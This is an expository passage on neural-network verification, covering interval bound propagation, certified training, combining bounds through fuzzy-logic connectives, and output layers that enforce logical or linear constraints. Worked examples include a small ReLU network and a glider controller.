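For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1, hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and output h₁ − h₂. IBP calculates that h₁ lies between 1 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. But the output is always 1. The lower limit of 0 would require x to be 0 in h₁ and 1 in h₂ at the same time. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that the bounds are loose because IBP ignores such dependencies between units, and that the error grows from layer to layer.

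Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that training can largely overcome this weakness. They trained networks to lower the worst loss that the limits allow. This training makes the limits tight, although they would be weak for an ordinary network. Their method outperformed more sophisticated ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the best recent methods of certified training all build on interval bound propagation.

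The guarantee applies to a particular box. For classification robustness, each new image has its own box and needs its own calculation, which may fail. When a controller property concerns one fixed box, a single successful calculation at the end of training proves the property for every input in that box.

### From bounds on the parts to a bound on the formula

IBP bounds a network's outputs, but a specification may combine many comparisons. The fuzzy connectives can extend these bounds to the whole formula. Suppose statement A has a truth degree of at least a throughout the box, and B at least b. A t-norm T is monotone, so "A and B" has a degree of at least T(a, b) throughout the box. The dual "or" is also monotone, so by induction the same argument covers every formula built from comparisons with "and" and "or". Negation reverses order, so a lower bound on "not A" requires an upper bound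 on A, which IBP also supplies.

We want to prove the property −0.2 ≤ output ≤ 2.3 for the small network above. We define the degree of each comparison as 0.5 plus the margin by which it holds, cut off at 0 and 1. IBP guarantees margins of at least 0.2 and 0.3, so the degrees are at least 0.7 and 0.8 everywhere in the box. The conjunction is then at least 0.7 in Gödel logic, 0.56 in product logic and 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic. If a conjunction has a degree above 0.5, so does each conjunct, so the Gödel and product bounds prove the property. The Łukasiewicz bound is not above 0.5, so it does not prove the property, even though IBP has proved each comparison separately.

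The product and Łukasiewicz values are too low because the output can't be 0 and 2 at once. At an output of 0, the first comparison has its lowest degree but the second has degree 1, so neither conjunction falls below 0.7. With the Gödel conjunction, which takes the minimum, the lowest value of "A and B" over the box is exactly the lower of the two separate minima. This makes it the best of the three for combining proofs, even though its gradient reaches only one conjunct at a time.

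The tighter property 0.5 ≤ output ≤ 1.5 holds with a margin of 0.5 on each side, because the output is always 1. But IBP only bounds the output between 0 and 2, so the guaranteed margins are both −0.5, both degrees are 0, and no t-norm can prove the property. Cutting the box in half solves the problem here. For x between 0 and 0.5, h₁ lies between 1 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half gives the same limits. In 784 dimensions, however, halving every side would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Another remedy is to carry linear expressions through the network instead of plain numbers. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) names CROWN as a tighter method of this kind. CROWN would find the exact answer here, because the x in h₁ cancels the x in h₂.

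Disjunctions are harder. "The output is at most 1.2 or at least 0.8" is true of every number, so it can be proved without knowing anything about the network. But if the output may lie anywhere between 0 and 2, either comparison can fail by 0.8, and combining their separate limits again gives 0. The proof succeeds only after the box is cut into at least five equal pieces. A verifier that negates the formula would search for an output both above 1.2 and below 0.8, and immediately find that none exists.

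The same argument works for DL2 and quantitative linear logic because their connectives are also monotone, but it uses upper bounds on losses instead of lower bounds on truth degrees. If the upper bound on a DL2 loss is 0, the property holds throughout the box. A loss of 0 at the points found by an attack isn't enough to prove this. The argument fails for the conjunction based on Signal Temporal Logic, because raising the value of one conjunct can lower the value of the whole.

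Researchers have connected these ideas only in part. Flinkow and colleagues leave certified training in their property-driven framework to future work. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) passes bounds through a network and then through a probabilistic logic component, but it verifies networks trained in other ways. The paper predicts that certified training would let its method verify substantially larger perturbations. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to what the glider needs. Its training objective includes a penalty computed from the set of states a system can reach over several time steps, and the number of steps grows during training.

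### Layers that enforce a constraint

A network can also be built so that it always satisfies a constraint. The simplest way to enforce "every pedestrian is a person" is to add a final layer that replaces the person score with the larger of the two scores. Scores of 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "person" become 0.8 and 0.8. With this layer, the rule holds for every input and all weights, at any cut-off. But the layer fixes every violation by raising the score of the consequent, "person". A layer that instead lowered the pedestrian score to 0.6 would enforce the rule equally well, and neither layer can determine which score was wrong.

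CCN+, which Giunchiglia and colleagues published in 2024, builds logical requirements on a classifier's labels into its output layer. The semantic probabilistic layer, introduced in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022), accepts general propositional constraints and treats the outputs as a probability distribution. It gives every forbidden combination of labels a probability of 0 and rescales the rest. If the two scores above are independent probabilities, the four combinations change as follows:

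| Pedestrian | Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| yes | no | 0.32 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| no | no | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The probability of "person" rises from 0.6 to 0.88 and that of "pedestrian" falls from 0.8 to 0.71, so this layer changes the probabilities on both sides of the rule. The rescaling divides by 0.68, which is also the truth degree that the product version of "not a, or c" gives this rule. Training with a logical loss is meant to raise that number, while the layer divides by it and so removes the violation at once. With many labels there are too many combinations to list, so the layer stores the distribution and the constraint as circuits, which let a program add up the probabilities efficiently.

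Other layers handle numbers. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents one for networks that generate artificial tables of data. The layer accepts linear inequalities combined in any way with "and", "or" and "not", so the allowed values may form separate regions. In the paper's example, x₅ must be at least x₁ and at most x₄, and if it exceeds x₂ it must be at least x₃. If x₁ to x₄ are 1, 3, 6 and 8, then x₅ must lie between 1 and 3 or between 6 and 8. The layer leaves allowed values alone and moves any other value to the nearest allowed one, so 4 becomes 3, 5 becomes 6 and 9 becomes 8.

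The layer sets the variables in order, and an early choice can leave no allowed value for a later one. In the example, no x₅ exists if x₁ is greater than x₄. Before training, the method therefore eliminates the variables one at a time, starting with the last, and derives the conditions that the earlier ones must meet. The number of derived conditions can grow faster than any polynomial, which limits the size of the specification. Stoian and Giunchiglia tested five generators in 25 settings. Without the layer, more than half of the generated rows broke the constraints in 13 settings, and every row did in five. With the layer, no rows broke them, and classifiers trained on the generated data improved by up to 21.4% in one measure of accuracy. In 2025, Kurscheidt and colleagues proposed the probabilistic algebraic layer, which also guarantees non-convex constraints, including algebraic ones.

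An output that is guaranteed to satisfy a constraint can still be wrong. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) gives a constraint on three yes-or-no outputs that forbids only 100 and 010. If a network predicts 100, changing any one of the three digits satisfies the constraint, but the constraint doesn't determine which digit to change. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) makes the related point that a network can satisfy every constraint and still attach the wrong meanings to its concepts.

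It's also unclear when these layers are worth building. On tasks generated by Buleshnyi and colleagues, a solver that computes the nearest allowed output after the network has finished did better than heuristic correction layers inside the network. On tasks with yes-or-no outputs, a model that predicts the outputs one after another and is never given the constraint had the best accuracy and almost no violations. This model was trained only on examples that satisfied the constraint, and its outputs aren't guaranteed to satisfy it.

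### What each approach can promise the glider

The three approaches suit different properties. A differentiable logic needs only a formula with usable gradients, and Flinkow and colleagues stress that it makes no assumptions about the network's architecture or the kind of data, but it guarantees nothing by itself. Certified training can prove a property over a box of inputs, but only if the limits are tight enough and the method can bound every operation in the network. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) reports that until very recently this heavily restricted the choice of architecture. A constraint layer guarantees its constraint on every input without calculating limits, but it acts on one output at a time.

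For the glider, a layer could enforce the first three properties exactly. It would check the drone's state and clip the command to the required range, such as 0.184 to 0.19 when the drone is near the line at the right pitch angle. It could also test x + y ≥ 2 directly, without the boxes that caused trouble in training. But clipping can make the command jump when the drone crosses the edge of a region, which would break the Lipschitz condition. The layer could not prevent this, because the condition compares the outputs at two inputs and the layer receives only one. Image robustness also compares outputs at two inputs, and nobody knows the true class of a new image. For properties like these, engineers still need a loss or a certified bound during training and a verifier afterwards. They can combine a logical loss with a constraint layer, since the loss works with any architecture.
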